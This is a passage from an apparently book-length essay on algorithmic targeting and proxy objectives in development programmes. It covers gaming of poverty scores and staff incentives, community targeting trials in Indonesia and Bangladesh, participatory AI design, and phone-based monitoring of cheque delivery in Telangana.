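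Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When staff followed up, 3.8% of patients in the assisted group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even perfect care could have improved this figure by only about four percentage points. The result is compatible with a large benefit to a few seriously ill patients. Part of the fall in errors may also have come from better notes, since the reviewers judged the written records and not the patients.

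### What better models can fix

Stronger models have since replaced all those used in these trials, so some of the failures should become rarer. A newer model makes fewer mistakes in maths, so pupils will copy fewer wrong answers. Its business advice may also be less misleading, particularly if the model first asks what the owner can afford.

Accuracy was not the only problem. A chatbot that always gave the right answer would raise practice scores further and be even more tempting to copy from. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pooled many studies, found no significant difference in learning between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT. This doesn't rule out larger benefits from later models.

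AI tutors may already be good enough for students who sit through a lesson. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains among people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate courses, although the AI tutors had only simple instructions. The researchers withheld the final test questions so that the tutors couldn't teach to them. Pupils in Tennessee could reach a tutor with one click but rarely used it, and a more knowledgeable tutor would not necessarily change that.

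In the Turkish experiment, the chatbot and the tutor both used GPT-4, but only the chatbot lowered test scores. The makers avoided the harm by changing what the tutor was supposed to do, without using a better model.

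## How applicants and staff respond to being scored

Applicants for a loan or a cash grant may have good reason to mislead the software that scores them, and so may staff whose pay depends on a count of their work. Developers often train a scoring model on data from people who had nothing to gain by changing their habits. Once money depends on those habits, some people change them, and the habits no longer predict poverty or good work as they did in the training data.

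Sometimes people change only what they tell an interviewer. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in Indonesia which found that after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% on a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a programme, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. There were anecdotes of families hiding assets and even borrowing children. Borrowing a child could help a family qualify under a proxy means test that treats larger families as poorer.

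### When another step is worth its cost

In many countries, people who are short of phone credit ring a friend and hang up so that the friend will call back and pay for the call. Suppose poor families make 30 of these missed calls a month and better-off families make 10. A programme wants to give each poor family $30 and each better-off family $10, so it pays $1 per missed call. If nobody knows the formula, every family gets the intended amount.

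Now suppose the formula gets out. Half the families in each group have no time to make extra calls. For the other half, the first extra call costs 5 cents' worth of trouble, the second 10 cents, and so on. They keep adding calls until the cost of another one equals the $1 it earns, which happens at 20:

extra calls = payment per call ÷ increase in cost with each call = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

The table shows what each family gets at two different rates. Both include a flat adjustment that keeps the average payment at $20.

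| Family | Right payment | At $1 a call | At 60 cents a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, no extra calls | $30 | $20 | $22.40 |
| Poor, extra calls | $30 | $40 | $29.60 |
| Better-off, no extra calls | $10 | $0 | $10.40 |
| Better-off, extra calls | $10 | $20 | $17.60 |

At $1 a call, a better-off family that games the formula gets as much as a poor family that doesn't. Every payment is wrong by $10, so the programme would do just as well to ignore phones and pay everyone $20. At 60 cents, families add only 12 calls and the average error falls to $4. If b is the payment per call in dollars, then:

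average squared error = 100 × (1 − b)² + 100 × b⁴

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to a useful sign of poverty, and the second is the loss from gaming. The total is lowest when b is about 0.59. If calls were easier to fake, the second term would be larger and the best value of b would be lower, no matter how well missed calls predicted poverty in the original data.

The damage comes from differences in how easily people can respond. If every family made 20 extra calls, deducting $20 from each payment would restore the right amounts. Gaming can even help if poor families find the extra calls easier to make, because the number of calls then separates them more clearly from richer families.

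Refitting the formula to new data can undo the adjustment. After families have responded to a rate of 60 cents, the rate that best fits their records is 74 cents. If the programme adopted it, families would make more calls and the average error would rise to about $5.40. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend that a designer who can commit to a rule give such data less weight than the records seem to justify.

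### An experiment with phones in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) builds this reasoning into model training and tests it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The researchers wrote an app that resembled those of digital lenders. It recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as how often they called and texted, and paid participants each week by mobile money.

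In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. They estimated that a reward of 1 cent per action would produce about 29 more outgoing texts a week but only two more outgoing calls. Incoming calls were harder to change because they depend on other people. The most able tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least able tenth.

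The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whom the app classified as a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Some participants saw only the target. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed how much different habits would earn (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). Half the formulas came from an ordinary model, fitted to behaviour from weeks when participants earned nothing extra for it. The others came from a model that accounted for gaming. For example, the ordinary formula for income deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, while the one that accounted for gaming deducted only 0.1 cents.

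The table shows the typical error across all the targets, which is the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their true characteristics.

| Conditions | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Adjusting the model for gaming made it perform slightly worse on unrewarded behaviour. When participants could see the formula, the adjusted model's error was 11% lower than the ordinary model's, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.021).

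The advantage may be smaller for a poverty score. For the income target alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other targets included the number of texts a person used to send, which is unusually easy to fake. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income among these participants, so neither formula was good at identifying who was poor.

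Björkegren and colleagues also simulated two common alternatives. Dropping every trait that is easy to fake discards useful information, and in some cases it left no good predictors. Repeated retraining sometimes helped for a few rounds and then made the decisions worse. In a simulation designed to make gaming matter a lot, the retrained model kept alternating between very different formulas, each of which fitted the latest data well but failed when people responded to it.

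### Secrecy and the right to a reason

Keeping the formulas secret worked in the short run. When participants saw only the target, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that lowered their pay. When they saw the formula, about 75% went in the direction that raised it. Compared with keeping the ordinary formulas hidden, revealing them increased the error by 23%, while revealing adjusted formulas instead increased it by only 9.3%.

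But a secret formula may not stay secret for long. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day. In Colombia, officials were the first to learn the formula. When a formula gets out in these ways, people with skills or contacts gain an advantage over honest applicants, who still don't know why they were turned down.

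Those applicants also need to know why they were refused so they can correct mistakes. The widow in Telangana who lost her food card could not dispute the claim that her late husband had owned a car until she knew it was on her record. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. An agency could tell the widow about the car without publishing every weight in its formula. She could then correct the record, but the public still couldn't judge whether owning a car should count so heavily. Applicants could also work out much of the formula by comparing the reasons they were given.

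The Kenyan experiment measured how much disclosing the formula reduced accuracy, but not this benefit, because participants had no faulty records to correct. In a programme with many such errors, publishing the formula could make decisions more accurate overall. The case for publishing is strongest when the traits are hard to fake and a wrongful refusal does serious harm. An agency can also estimate the loss of accuracy before it publishes the formula. Using only data from the earlier weeks, the researchers predicted that disclosure would increase the adjusted model's error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they later found.

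Choosing traits that are hard to fake can make explanations harder to understand. Day-to-day variation in someone's texting was much harder to manipulate than the number of texts, but a refused applicant would struggle to see what it had to do with her. When people can change a trait only by making a real sacrifice, some may make that sacrifice to qualify. For example, a family may put up with a leaking thatched roof because a metal one would disqualify it.

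### Nurses in Rajasthan

Staff can often change a count more easily than applicants can, because they or their supervisors write the records. In Udaipur district in Rajasthan, India, a survey in 2002 and 2003 found small government health centres closed 56% of the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports a trial of a scheme to make nurses turn up. A local charity, Seva Mandir, installed time-stamping machines in randomly chosen centres, and each nurse had to stamp a register three times on every monitored day. If she missed more than half of those days in a month, the health administration was supposed to dock her pay for each absence. She was supposed to be suspended after a second such month.

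The researchers checked attendance separately through unannounced visits. In centres with one nurse, where monitoring took place on Mondays, they found:

| Period | Nurse present, monitored centres | Nurse present, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

The rules had not changed, but officials had stopped them from having any effect. An absence did not count if the nurse was at a meeting or doing health work in the villages, and her superiors could decide whether to accept her claim. These exempt days increased even though the number of official meetings had not. Some nurses also broke their machines, a few of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and then stayed away to avoid getting new ones.

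J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors with any discretion over such incentives will quickly undermine them. That fits this case, but nurses do have real work outside the centre, such as vaccinating children, and a rule without exemptions would have punished them for doing it. Someone outside the nurses' chain of command could have checked their claims for exemptions instead.

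Attendance was also a poor proxy for care. When more nurses came to work, the number of patients did not detectably rise, and an open centre had fewer than one patient at a time on average. Most people had already turned to private practitioners and traditional healers, and many suspected the nurses of caring only about sterilizing them. A few months of better attendance may not have been enough to win them back.

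### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a two-year programme that gave teachers prizes, such as suits and tea sets, for their school's results in district exams. The prizes were worth 21 to 43% of a typical month's salary. The programme ran in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100 in western Kenya. To stop teachers from pushing weak pupils out, the charity that ran the programme gave absent pupils very low marks, usually 15 out of 100, but zero in English.

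This protection gave schools an easier way to win the prize. The average mark was 38, so persuading an absent pupil of average ability to sit a paper added 23 points to the school's total, as much as raising 23 other pupils' marks by one point each. By the second year, schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. About two-thirds of the gain came from more pupils taking the exams, and the dropout rate did not change.

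Marks on the rewarded exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, but marks on a separate test with no prizes attached showed no detectable gain. Pupils in the programme improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer. Their schools held more exam-preparation sessions. Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed said they set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils reported no difference. Unannounced visits showed no improvement in teachers' attendance.

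The advantage on the prize formula disappeared in the year after the programme ended. The effect on learning is less certain, because the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded tests could be due to chance and the later exam data were too imprecise to rule out a lasting gain. The prizes did not detectably reduce other teaching, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of pay suggests they could. They may have helped poorer pupils prepare for the exam that decides secondary school places, though a pupil who gains a place may displace another.

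### Where a rewarded count improved learning

Seva Mandir, the charity in the nurse trial, had already reduced absence among teachers in the same district. Teachers in its own schools were absent 40% of the time, so it monitored them with cameras and made their pay depend on attendance. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* reports that pupils received about 30% more days of teaching. Banerjee and colleagues report that teacher absence halved and test scores rose by 0.2 standard deviations.

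The charity ran the schools, so health officials could not excuse teachers' absences. The teachers also had pupils waiting for them, whereas few people wanted to see the nurses whom monitoring brought in to the health centres. The scheme did not raise enrolment or pupils' attendance, but children who already came to school found their teacher there more often.

Rewarding test scores can work too. Glewwe and colleagues describe a trial in India in which paying teachers for higher scores also improved results on unfamiliar types of question and in subjects that earned no bonus. As in Kenya, teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but did not come to school more often. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better exam technique, but the results in other subjects suggest pupils may also have learned more.

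### Training on distorted records

Automated systems can inherit all these distortions from the records people leave behind. Suppose a health ministry trains a model on attendance registers to choose which health centres to inspect. Asha comes to work on 12 of 20 monitored days, and the register shows eight absences. Meena comes on only six, but her supervisor exempts 12 of the days she misses, so the register shows two absences. The model will pick Asha's centre for inspection over Meena's, although Meena missed more days.

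The inspections would then seem to confirm the choice, because inspectors will sometimes find Asha absent but will never visit Meena. In Udaipur, attendance among the monitored nurses in two-nurse centres fell from over 60% to about 30%, yet official records showed no rise in unexcused absence. Software trained on those records would have missed the decline.

The same problem could arise if a ministry used the Kenyan prize formula to find struggling schools. The ministry would move help away from schools that had persuaded more pupils to sit the exam, even if the pupils had learned nothing more. In a poverty survey, families who expect their answers to affect their benefits may understate what they own and what they eat. A model trained on the survey would then have errors in both its label and the traits it uses.

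ARMMAN's phone logs are less vulnerable to gaming because a mother has little to gain by playing a health message without listening to it. That could change if ARMMAN paid health workers according to how much the mothers they called listened. A worker could ask a mother to leave each message running for 31 seconds, and the next version of the software would be trained to treat calls to women like her as effective.

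## What local people know that the data omit

Patients who find Meena's health centre locked know that she is absent, even if the register marks her absence as excused. People who live with a programme often know things that its software has no data on, and their knowledge can reveal different faults in a proxy objective.

| Fault in the objective | What local people may know |
|---|---|
| It aims at the wrong thing | What makes a life good or poor where they live |
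| It picks the wrong people | Who is in need now, and who could do most with help |
| It rewards use that leads nowhere | Why people receive a service and don't act on it |
| It ignores harm | Quarrels, extra work and other effects that nobody records |

Two arguments explain why a central office lacks this knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge is scattered among people who each know the circumstances of their own time and place. A neighbour knows, for example, that the father next door lost his job last week. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described practical skill that people gain from experience and find hard to write down, such as a midwife's sense that a birth is going wrong. A programme can learn about the lost job if it asks in time, but it may have to give the midwife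 some say in decisions to use her skill.

Questions about what makes a life good involve values as well as facts, so a more accurate survey of what people eat and buy can't settle how much a widow's isolation should count.

### Villagers' idea of poverty in Indonesia

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of choosing poor households in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods averaging 54 households each. Each chosen household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage. In a third of the neighbourhoods, officials visited every home and applied a proxy means test based on 49 traits.

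In another third, residents met and ranked all the households themselves. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest household and the other for the best off, and residents agreed where to place a card for each household. The remaining neighbourhoods used a hybrid method, in which residents ranked the households and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

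The formula did slightly better than the meetings when judged by consumption, misclassifying 30% of households compared with 33%, a difference that was only marginally significant. Most of the meetings' extra mistakes involved households near the cut-off, and the meetings identified the very poor about as well as the formula did.

Residents nevertheless preferred the choices made at the meetings. Afterwards, 57% of households in the formula neighbourhoods said the list had left out somebody poor, compared with 38% where residents had chosen. Comment boxes received an average of 1.7 complaints per neighbourhood under the formula and 0.6 under the meetings.

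The next table shows how closely each method's ranking agreed with three other measures. A figure of 1 means the method and the measure rank households in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Measure of well-being | Formula | Residents' meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
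| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The meetings' results look inaccurate only if consumption is the right measure. They matched how people saw their own lives better than the formula's results did, which makes them hard to dismiss as ignorance or bias.

Residents judged poverty by more than consumption. Among households with the same consumption per person, they considered those headed by widows poorer, and those with influential relatives or bank savings better off. They also considered larger households better off, presumably because people who live together share some costs. Most of these judgements concern how well a household could earn a living or get through a bad year, which current consumption doesn't measure.

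The size of the adjustment for widows can be estimated from the trial's results. On a scale from 0 for the poorest household to 1 for the richest, a household's place in the meetings' ranking rose by 0.197 for each unit of the logarithm of consumption. Widows' households ranked 0.108 lower than others with the same consumption and other traits. So the difference in consumption that would have the same effect as widowhood is:

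e^(−0.108 ÷ 0.197) = 0.58

Residents ranked a widow's household about the same as one that consumed 42% less. The adjustment they intended was probably smaller, because errors in the consumption survey make the link between consumption and rank look weaker than it is.

Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of whether the list was right. People were just as satisfied in neighbourhoods where only a few local leaders could attend the meeting as in those where everyone could. Alatas and colleagues suspect that people valued knowing the decision was made locally. That has some worth in itself, but a procedure people like could still leave out a hungry family.

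A later study, *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the approach works outside a small trial. It covers a higher-stakes experiment and a national expansion in Indonesia, both of which performed about as well as the original trial. Villages again gave extra weight to widowhood, along with recent illness. Community targeting was still slightly less accurate about consumption than a fully up-to-date proxy means test.

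Few governments have an up-to-date formula, however. In the original trial, the formula missed 52% of the poor and the meetings missed about 54%. If poverty scores went out of date as quickly as they do elsewhere, residents might match a formula that was a year or two old. Their ranking would go out of date too, but repeating it would be cheaper. The meetings cost $65 per village to administer and the formula cost $146, or $110 and $153 including the value of residents' time.

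### Who is in need now

In Indonesia, neighbours' private rankings of households contained information about consumption that the formula had missed. Neighbours are expected to have the greatest advantage over the formula when a family's fortunes have just changed, but they did not rank households that had recently lost income any lower than others with the same consumption. They may not have known about the loss, or may have thought that current consumption already reflected it.

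Results from southern Bangladesh give less support for relying on neighbours' judgement. Aiken and colleagues arranged meetings of 12 to 25 residents to identify the poorest households in each neighbourhood. The residents' rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 with consumption, compared with 0.65 for a proxy means test. As in Indonesia, the meetings favoured widows and widowers, who were about 12 percentage points more likely to be selected than similar households with the same consumption.

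In Bangladesh, the formula agreed better than the meetings did even with households' ratings of their own wealth, the reverse of the Indonesian result. A different idea of poverty therefore can't explain the whole gap there, and a programme can't assume that a community meeting will reflect how people see their lives.

The form of the question may have affected how closely residents' answers matched consumption. When residents privately rated how well off their neighbours were, the correlation with consumption was 0.23. When they ranked neighbours against one another, it was 0.03. Unlike a rating, a ranking of eight households can't show that all eight are poor. People's ratings of themselves had a higher correlation, 0.40, but no money depended on those answers. If it had, some people would have had a reason to describe themselves as poorer than they were.

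### Who could make most of a grant

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) tested whether neighbours could predict who would benefit from money, which is harder than judging who is poor. They studied 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, India. Owners met in groups of about five neighbours and predicted how much each member's monthly profit would rise after a $100 grant. The researchers then gave grants to a random third of the owners.

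On average, a grant raised monthly household income by about $9.50 and business profit by about $11.40. Among owners whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third, the gain was $24 to $30, depending on whether the researchers measured income or profit. They could not detect any gain in the bottom third. They estimated that using neighbours' predictions to choose recipients would have roughly tripled the total return on the grants.

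The predictions also added information beyond a long list of facts about each owner and business. A lender using software to choose whom to fund could therefore collect all those facts and still miss something that a neighbour knows. Each extra neighbour's opinion improved the predictions, up to the four that the study used. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that did not change the conclusions.

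Hussam and colleagues then told half of the groups that their answers about profits, income and assets would affect who got a grant, which gave people a reason to lie. The correlation between those answers and the truth was 30 to 34% lower than in groups whose answers were only for research. People favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends.

One remedy was to pay people for honesty. The researchers asked participants for their own answer and for how they expected others to answer. A scoring rule then compared the reports within each group and set payments so that honesty earned the most on average, without anyone needing to know the true answer. Participants heard only that honest people would earn about 100 rupees extra on average, two-thirds of a day's wage.

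In VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), the researchers write that payment "virtually eliminated" the temptation to lie for favourites. Their paper supports this for answers about other people, but payment did little to make people more accurate about themselves. A programme could ignore what people say about themselves, since adding these answers did not noticeably improve predictions of who would gain.

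Everyone in the trial predicted the gains from a grant before hearing that any answers would affect the grants, so they had little reason to lie. The trial did not test whether such predictions would stay as accurate if a lender used them year after year. Participants might also learn to exploit the scoring rule.

Even if every prediction were correct, a community that cares most about its poorest members might reject a list of the owners who would gain most.

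### Why families heard advice and did not follow it

The Kilkari trial found that recorded messages did not detectably improve infant feeding. In *Another voice in the crowd*, Scott, Ummer and colleagues (2021) investigated why by interviewing 29 mothers in the trial and many of their husbands and relatives. They chose households whose phones had played a moderate or large share of the messages, so failure to receive the calls could not be the main explanation.

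The person who heard a message was often not the one it was meant for. The mother was the main listener in about a third of the households and her husband in another third, and in the rest both heard some calls. Only two couples said they discussed the messages. One man who heard a call while out at work said he had forgotten it by the time he got home. In one family, the father-in-law next door had been listening without telling anyone.

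Mothers who did hear the advice often thought they were already following it. Kilkari told them to give babies nothing except breast milk for six months. Many took this as encouragement to breastfeed, which they were already doing, but they also gave their babies water or ghutti, a traditional paste that may contain herbs, nuts or dried fruit. Some people remembered the messages as recommending foods they had warned against. One grandmother did this right after the interviewer played her the recording.

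Families also saw what looked like evidence that their own methods worked. When a baby recovered from diarrhoea, they thought the ghutti or water had helped, although these may have contributed to the illness. Every mother had given her child the thin water from cooked lentils, which Kilkari advised against, and none thought her child was underfed. One couple said their child was not underfed even though a health worker had referred the child to a feeding centre for being underweight.

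Older relatives had more authority than the recorded advice. A mother who had told her mother-in-law about the advice against ghutti said that "whatever the elders will say we follow that only". She said she didn't know why the doctor in the recording opposed it. The message the interviewers played included praise for breast milk but no explanation of what was wrong with ghutti, so she had no answer when her mother-in-law defended it.

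Contraception differed in ways that may explain why its use changed. Husbands had a say in it, so a message that reached only the husband could still matter. Some couples were unhappy with traditional methods, and many said health workers told them little about the alternatives. People also feared condoms less than pills or devices, which they associated with pain and bleeding.

These explanations are plausible, but the interviews can't prove them. Scott and colleagues already knew the trial's results, and they found no clear case in which a call had changed a couple's contraception. They also didn't interview families who rarely answered, whose reasons may differ.

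The interviews show that local knowledge can be useful even when local beliefs are wrong. Mothers were mistaken about ghutti, but they were the best source on why the advice had failed. A system that maximizes minutes of audio would keep sending the same message. Someone who had spoken to these families might instead explain the reason for the advice, include grandmothers, or arrange for a health worker to answer questions.

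### Side effects that programme records miss

Records of completed payments show who received money, but not what happened afterwards between neighbours or among local officials. Before the Indonesian trial, the government ran a national cash programme that selected households using a formula and help from local leaders. Its lists of recipients provoked protests. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part, and some village leaders resigned rather than defend the lists to residents.

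The trial had milder versions of the same trouble. Staff had difficulty handing out the money in about 14% of the formula neighbourhoods and about 7% of those where residents chose. Neighbourhood heads who feared a dispute at a public meeting could ask staff to deliver the money door to door. Staff paid people at public meetings in 58% of the formula neighbourhoods and about 66% of the others.

Some side effects fall on the people who seem to benefit most. In Amravati, top-ranked owners who won a grant worked about ten more hours a week than similar owners who did not. Profit is usually calculated without subtracting the value of the owner's work. Subtracting it lowered the estimated monthly return for the top third to about 23%, which is still high. But an owner who gave up sleep or time with children might not think the extra profit was worth it, and a lender would have to ask to find out.

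### Local elites and people who stay silent

To test whether village leaders would favour their own families, Alatas and colleagues limited half the meetings to no more than seven people, whom the neighbourhood head invited. These meetings made about as many mistakes as the open ones. Overall, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money when residents chose than when the formula did.

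That is good evidence against capture by elites in this setting, but the payment was only $3. Leaders may not risk their reputations for a day's wage, and they may find ways to manipulate the process once it becomes routine. The later Indonesian results are reassuring because the lists remained accurate when more was at stake, but a list can be accurate on average and still include a leader's relative who doesn't qualify.

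Favouritism need not involve leaders. The owners in Amravati lied mostly to help friends and relatives. A programme that watches only for favouritism by powerful people could miss a group of neighbours who promote one another, leaving a newcomer with no relatives nearby at the bottom.

Favouritism at the meetings is easier to measure than reluctance to speak. Holding meetings during the day raised the share of households represented by a woman by about 10 percentage points, to 49%, but did not change who was chosen. The women may have agreed with the men, or they may not have felt free to disagree. Facilitators said that only 15% of the meetings were dominated by a few people, but they may not have noticed when someone kept quiet out of deference. The private rankings agreed closely with the lists from the meetings, which is some reassurance. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues also found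 no evidence that meetings systematically left out ethnic minorities or socially isolated households.

Members of a community sometimes want different things. Most of the Kilkari families said they wanted few children, but "few" meant two to some and four to others, and many wanted at least one son. A programme that adopted the preference for sons as its objective would satisfy many parents while treating daughters as less valuable. A young mother may also want something different from the mother-in-law whose orders she follows. Asking "the community" what it wants then means deciding whose answer counts, which is a choice of welfare weights.

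### Putting local judgement into the objective

A programme could hold meetings in a sample of villages, train a formula to predict where residents would rank each household instead of what the household consumes, and use that formula everywhere else. Suppose the present formula estimates a widow's consumption at $3.50 a day and the cut-off is $2.50. Multiplying $3.50 by 0.58, the rough adjustment from the Indonesian meetings, gives $2.03, so she would qualify.

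Basing a formula on meetings in a sample of villages would carry residents' values into the software but leave out much of their current knowledge. The formula could reflect the view that widows deserve priority, but meetings in other villages wouldn't reveal that a particular father lost his job last week. The programme would still need someone in his village to report it. It would also have to check that people in the sampled villages shared the values of those elsewhere.

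Lee and colleagues (2019) tried a more direct method in *WeBuildAI*, a project with a Pittsburgh food-rescue charity that sends donated food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, receiving organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible destinations that differed in factors such as travel time and local poverty. The researchers used these choices to build a model of each participant's priorities, then counted each model's output as a vote on where each donation should go.

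The vote used a Borda count, which gives more points to options that a voter ranks higher. Suppose there are three possible destinations and each group has one vote, which gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third.

| Group | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant pantry in a poor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Receiving organisations | 0 | 1 | 2 |
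| Staff | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The shelter wins. If the receiving organisations' vote counted four times, the totals would be 4, 8 and 9, and the food would go to the distant pantry. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each group's opinion matters before the vote can settle a disagreement. Lee and colleagues asked the participants about this too, which made the choice visible, though it still had to be made.

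Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers reported a fairer distribution of food. The project did not measure whether anybody ate better, so it shows that people without technical training can help set an objective, but not that the objective improves welfare.

The PACT framework (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies) from Bondi and colleagues would involve affected people earlier and give them more power. They would join as partners throughout a project and decide which freedoms and opportunities it should expand. A project counts as good only if it takes concrete steps to empower all members of the community, which would rule out a policy that served parents by neglecting daughters.

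Bondi and colleagues also warn that people's preferences depend on their circumstances. A woman who has never had her own phone may not ask for one, and may say that messages to her husband's phone are enough. Recording her preference would build her disadvantage into the objective. Correcting for it is also risky, because an outsider who decides what she would want in better circumstances takes the choice away from her again. PACT offers guiding questions for such cases, but Bondi and colleagues have not tested whether projects that use these questions produce better results.

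### Consultation after the goal is fixed

Critics of participatory AI say that developers often consult people only after making the main decisions. Sloane and colleagues (2020) warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that consultation can become "participation-washing", which makes a project look legitimate without giving anyone power over it. A charity might ask mothers what time they want calls and which voice they prefer, without ever asking whether they would rather have a nurse visit.

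Kilkari's developers used human-centred design, which involves studying and consulting users, but they did this work in the state of Bihar. The interviews took place in Madhya Pradesh, where some women could not explain the terms the recordings used for family planning and contraception. Better consultation could have fixed the vocabulary, but the developers would have had to ask a broader question to learn that some families wanted health workers to do a better job of explaining contraception in person.

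The hybrid method in Indonesia comes close to testing this criticism. Residents spent nearly two hours ranking their neighbours, but officials could overrule the ranking because they made the final choice using a formula that predicted consumption. Households were no more satisfied than where officials used the formula alone, although neighbourhood heads were happier and complaints fell somewhat. The hybrid was no better than the residents' meetings at finding people with low consumption, and it cost more than either of the other methods.

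Birhane (2026), in *AI for Good*, argues that governments should support small projects that communities build for themselves and should demand sound evidence before accepting companies' claims of social benefit. Community projects should meet the same standard of evidence. Local control gives people a chance to choose a better goal, but the results of the meetings in Bangladesh matched households' ratings of their own wealth less closely than a formula did.

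## Feedback that reveals failure after launch

A programme can consult people carefully before launch and still end up with a bad objective, and its own figures may not show the fault. Suppose a cash programme pays every family whose predicted consumption is below $2.50 a day. Each month its manager checks what share of the money went to families below $2.50, and the result is always 100% because the check uses the same prediction as the payments. The check will always miss a family whose father lost his job but whose metal roof kept their predicted consumption at $2.62.

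To catch a fault like this, feedback needs three things:

- **An independent measure.** It has to record something other than the proxy, such as whether the family has enough to eat.
- **Reach.** It has to include people the system refused or lost, as well as those it serves.
- **Authority.** It has to go to someone who can change the system.

Many sources of feedback lack at least one of these. ARMMAN's phone logs go to people who could change SAHELI, but the logs record listening, which the software already maximizes. Ratings of an AI tutor leave out pupils who stopped using it. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* (Buntaine and Daniels, 2020) suggests that reports from citizens often achieve little because they never reach an official who can punish mismanagement.

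### Ringing farmers in Telangana

In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began handing out about $0.9 billion in cheques to 5.7 million farmers so they could buy seed and fertilizer before the monsoon. Local agricultural officers ran the village meetings where farmers collected the cheques. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) tested whether officers would distribute the cheques better if they knew the government would phone farmers to ask about it.

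The researchers randomly chose 122 of the state's 498 officers. The commissioner of agriculture told them by video that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers and that they and their supervisors would see the results. Callers asked whether and when the cheque had arrived, whether the farmer had cashed it and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The researchers measured the effect using bank records of cashed cheques, so an officer could not improve the result by coaching farmers.

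| Farmers who cashed their cheque | Officers not told of calls | Increase where officers were told |
|---|---|---|
| Before the monsoon | 69% | 2.4 points |
| At any time | 83% | 1.3 points |
| At any time, quarter with the least land | 68% | 2.2 points |

The 1.3-point gain means 7.8% fewer farmers went unpaid. The calls cost about $36,000 and got about $1 million more to farmers, a cost of 3.6 cents for each extra dollar.

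Officers worked harder because they expected the calls. The reports came out in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would cash. The trial is therefore good evidence that monitoring improves delivery, but it did not test whether managers would read such reports and correct a fault.

The calls provided an independent measure because they recorded what farmers received, not what officers said they had handed out. But they could not reach everyone, since only 61% of entries in the land register had a phone number. Among farmers without one, 28% never cashed their cheque, compared with 10% of the others. At those rates, farmers the call centre could not ring made up nearly two-thirds of those who went unpaid. Officers do not seem to have neglected these farmers, because payment before the monsoon rose by about as much in both groups. However, the estimate for farmers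 without a number was too uncertain to establish that more of them were ever paid.

The calls also could not have revealed a fault in the scheme's aim. The scheme paid by the acre, so a farmer with ten acres got about $570 and one with half an acre got about $30. The call centre rang people on the land register, so labourers who owned no land never got a call. Of the farmers it reached, 93% were satisfied. To find exclusion errors, a programme has to ring people it refused and people who never applied.

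Call data can also mislead managers about individual staff. Farmers' answers matched the bank records in 89% of cases, but each officer's rating rested on a small sample. Only 47% of the officers whom the calls placed in the worst fifth were also in the worst fifth according to the bank. Muralidharan and colleagues consider the data good enough for deciding which officers to push, but perhaps not for suspending or promoting them.

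### Report cards for clinics in Uganda

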